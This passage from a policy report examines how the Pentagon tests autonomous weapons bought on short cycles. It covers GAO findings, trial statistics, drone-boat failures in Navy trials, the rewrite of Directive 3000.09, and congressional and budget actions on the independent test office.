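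GAO made 13 recommendations for rewriting the Pentagon's and the services' policies. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation would have required the Navy to write user agreements into its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already called for programs to work with fleet operators, but GAO did not consider that equivalent. The Pentagon agreed that testers should help shape acquisition strategies, but argued that test policy alone could not require this and that acquisition policy had to change first.

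All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy expected to finish most of their changes by the end of 2027. The new acquisition policies are due by January 2028. GAO drafted its review before the November 2025 overhaul and did not assess it, but on this schedule programs could be buying faster for two years before all the new testing rules are in place.

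### What short cycles still need

Frequent testing takes a lot of people. A five-year software program that delivers every year gives testers at least five releases to judge, while a traditional program might give them one finished weapon. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supported a shift to continuous testing in its *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), but listed a trained test workforce and modern infrastructure among the requirements. Hegseth cut the test office's staff the following year. The services run the tests themselves and could hire more testers, but officials from several of them told GAO that they struggle to match private-sector pay for people with digital skills.

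Automation could make up part of the difference. The Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges and can run far more trials on them than on the ground. However, testers often depend on a program's budget to pay for such tools. They must also check the simulations against real tests, and some programs have lacked the resources to do so.

Short cycles also leave less evidence about each version. Suppose soldiers fly a drone 300 times and it never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. If the flights are independent and equally difficult, testers can rule out an error rate above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the company released ten versions during those flights, and each flew 30 times, testers could not use those 30 flights alone to rule out a 9 percent error rate in the version that troops receive. They could also use data from earlier versions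 if someone has checked that the updates did not change how the drone recognizes vehicles. A single late test can also leave testers without evidence about the current version, because all 300 flights may have used software that the company has already replaced.

User feedback is not independent either. Soldiers who fly a drone for months learn to work around its quirks, and their unit may be eager to keep it. A contest among 25 vendors shows which drones operators prefer, but even the winner may be too unreliable for combat. An independent tester can decide beforehand what counts as a failure and report to someone other than the official who is trying to field the drone. GAO's four practices would bring testers in earlier and give them better tools, but do not determine whom the testers report to.

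## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

Hegseth's case for shrinking the test office depends on the assumption that independent testing delays weapons. If it rarely does, the Pentagon has given up scrutiny for little gain in speed.

### Why programs run late

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, puts much of the blame on immature technology. A program that starts before its key parts are proven has to finish developing them while the production schedule runs. Of 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered. Nine programs that started with several such technologies made limited progress on them. Of eight programs GAO examined that were still in the middle tier, seven had technologies that needed more development.

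The middle tier's lighter review makes it a useful test of the reformers' claim. GAO found middle-tier programs that ended without a capability the services could field, so fewer reviews did not make the technology mature sooner. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that fast programs start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately.

GAO's other explanations include overly prescriptive requirements and optimistic schedules. Most programs also reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing the staff they had lost. Independent testing is not among GAO's main explanations. But GAO did not measure how many days finished weapons waited for someone to approve a test plan, the figure the reformers would need.

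The argument is old. When J. Michael Gilmore was Director, the House Armed Services Committee looked for officials who could slow acquisition and targeted the test office first, according to Defense Daily's *Gilmore*. Gilmore's office had already examined 67 delayed programs in 2011 and found that most had slipped for more than one reason. The most common reason was a performance problem that testing had exposed, while difficulty in carrying out the tests was much rarer.

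The office was judging its own record, so GAO's outside review is better evidence. *Operational Testing* (2015) found that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes with the services and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

Both studies distinguish the discovery of a fault from its cause. If an operational test shows that a radar overheats, the delay to the program comes from the overheating rather than from the test. This distinction supports the reformers' case for involving testers earlier, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon needs fewer testers.

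None of this evidence covers small drones well. The test office normally requires 30 days' notice for a test plan. That is less than 1 percent of a 12-year program, but longer than two release cycles for a drone whose software changes every two weeks. Independent testing could therefore be a minor cause of delay for a fighter and a serious one for a drone, but nobody has published the figures needed to determine whether it is.

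### How many trials are enough

If a drone attacks the wrong object with probability *p* on each flight, the chance that *n* independent flights pass without such an attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

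That is why testers need about 300 flights without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1 percent. One failure raises the 1 percent requirement from 299 flights to 473, and two failures raise it to 628.

Reformers are right that such a demanding test can also hold back a weapon that deserves to pass. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

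The formula is the same for an artillery fuze, so autonomy does not by itself raise the number of trials, but it changes what the trials have to sample. Fuzes often fail because of defects in individual units, such as a bad solder joint, and firing 300 of them samples that variation directly. Every drone in a batch carries the same target-recognition software. If the software mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a missile launcher, all of the drones will tend to make that mistake. Flying more of them over an empty range won't reveal it, so testers have to vary the scenes as well as the drones.

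Repeated flights over the same scene provide much less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose testers fly 30 times a day for ten days, with the same vehicles, terrain and weather throughout each day. If the correlation between results on the same day is 0.3, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the 300 flights by 1 + (29 × 0.3), or 9.7. That leaves the equivalent of about 31 independent flights, which can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 percent.

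A new environment weakens the evidence for the same reason. Three hundred failure-free flights in the Nevada desert are weak evidence that the drone will work in a Baltic forest in winter, where it will see different backgrounds and partly hidden vehicles. An opponent makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the software fails and then creating them. Testers can estimate an average failure rate for the conditions they have chosen, but that rate may not hold under the conditions an enemy creates.

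Software updates raise a related problem. Retraining a recognition model on images of snow can change how it classifies objects in sand, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Testers can replay sensor data from earlier flights through the new version, which is inexpensive and catches many such errors. But the recordings can't show where the drone would have flown next if it had classified an object differently, and they contain no scenes that the earlier flights missed.

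On balance, autonomous weapons need more varied testing than conventional ones, and some of it needs repeating after each significant update. The amount of testing needed depends on the consequences of a failure. A drone that gets lost over the sea wastes money, while one that attacks an ambulance kills people the operator never meant to target. An autonomous weapon should also be compared with the weapon that would be used instead, since human operators misidentify targets too.

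### Faults found in trials and in combat

Most of the failures that journalists have documented appeared in trials. In August 2025 Reuters reported that in a Navy trial off California the previous month, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the Navy's boats, said it stood behind the safety of its products.

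The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril, a defense start-up, had failed to carry out their tasks in a Navy trial that May. Sailors warned afterward that the problems could get people killed. Anduril's uncrewed jet fighter had also suffered engine damage in a ground test. The company replied that such setbacks are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its products.

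The Navy found these faults in trials, which if anything favors the reformers, who want sailors to try equipment early and often. The faults do not directly support the critics' prediction that faults will reach troops unrecorded. But the critics can still point out that BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month for the Navy, according to Reuters. Such trials protect troops only if the Navy fixes the faults it finds before it relies on the boats.

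The Journal's account of combat in Ukraine supports the critics more directly. Members of Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius loitering munition crashed and missed its targets, and they stopped using it in 2024. But that was before Hegseth cut the test office, and it is unclear whether American testers already knew of the problems.

Slow procurement has not prevented such failures either. In 2003 batteries of the Patriot air-defense system, a product of traditional procurement, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three crew members. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed poorly, a problem already apparent in many training exercises. Documenting faults is necessary but may not be enough, since in this case people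 had recorded a serious fault and nobody had fixed it.

None of the recent American cases involved a quickly bought weapon choosing the wrong target in combat. The public record is limited, though, because companies and the military services have little reason to publicize failures and much of the test data is classified.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

If an autonomous weapon is not on the oversight list, much of the pressure to test it properly comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set that deadline, also calls for annual reviews after the update to keep pace with AI.

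Both sides can find support in the memorandum. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and he told national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also required AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and ordered "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. He defined robustness to include maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. He gave no failure rates and did not say who should judge the results.

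Other parts of the memorandum could improve testing. Trump set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a company could not secretly retrain a drone's targeting software, but the government would still have to decide whether to test the new version before approving it.

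Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter a week later (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how the changes might endanger troops. He wrote that any update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm.

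Gallego's most original argument starts with an ally that might restrict American use of its bases or airspace after its citizens die in an accident with an autonomous weapon. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded hastily. If he is right, testers should devote more of their limited trials to deliberate deception, including deception in places where American forces operate among friendly civilians.

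The deadline passed on September 3, 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It could have finished the text without releasing it, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it will keep the testing section or the senior reviews. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting over.

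The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems need the extra tests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that the Pentagon should also count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of an autonomous weapon. Under the current definition, a program could describe such software as an aid to human decisions and test it less strictly. A broader definition would close that gap, but it would also give a small group of testers far more to examine.

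### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far done more to require reports than to set testing standards. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the section amends a reporting provision in the previous year's act. Lawmakers will learn that an official has waived a review, but this requirement doesn't give them the test results.

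The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further. It would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would help testers find out why a drone hit the wrong vehicle, which is often hard to tell from the wreckage.

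The test office would have to ensure that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. It now has that kind of authority over a small program only if the Director puts the program on the oversight list. The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The public debate lacks information on how often these weapons fail, and the repository would start to provide it, at least to people with access.

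The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so its draft is not hostile to them. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Writing the rules into law would matter most if the new directive turned out weaker than the old one.

The House bill, H.R. 8800, includes a section on the test office's deputy directors, according to the text on the tracking site Bill Sponsor. GAO found that those posts lost their senior rank in the 2025 reorganization.

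Neither chamber's text is law yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on June 15. Congress had not passed a final act by September 3, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Lawmakers were still weighing additions to the final act on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Negotiators could still change or remove the testing provisions.

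### The money for independent testing

The Senate committee would give the test office more work in the same year the Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) breaks the request down as follows.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | $151.5 million | $101.4 million |
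| Live-fire test and evaluation | $108.1 million | $11.0 million |
| Operational test activities and analyses | $76.5 million | None |
| Total | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |

Hegseth had predicted savings, but Congress gave the office almost as much for fiscal 2026 as the $348.7 million it received for 2025. The 2027 request is therefore the first real attempt to cut the office's budget. The Pentagon's tables include no reasons for the cuts, so it is unclear whether the services would take over any of the live-fire work. The operational testing line would fall by a third, much less than the headline figure, but the money for test activities and analyses would be eliminated.

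House appropriators have given the testing office mixed support. *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that in June 2025 they said they were "concerned" about the reorganization and wrote that the need for independent operational testing was widely understood to be growing. Their draft spending bill from a year later would give the office $127.4 million, which is $15 million more than the Pentagon requested but would restore only about 7 percent of the proposed cut (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). The full committee approved its bill 34 to 27 on June 24 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

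The Senate was further behind, as its Appropriations Committee (2026) had yet to debate a draft dated November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained about the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technologies and proposed about $92 billion more than the Pentagon's discretionary request, with drones among the priorities. If Congress adopts the extra drone money and anything close to the House figure for the test office, the Pentagon will buy many more uncrewed systems and have far less money for independent testing.
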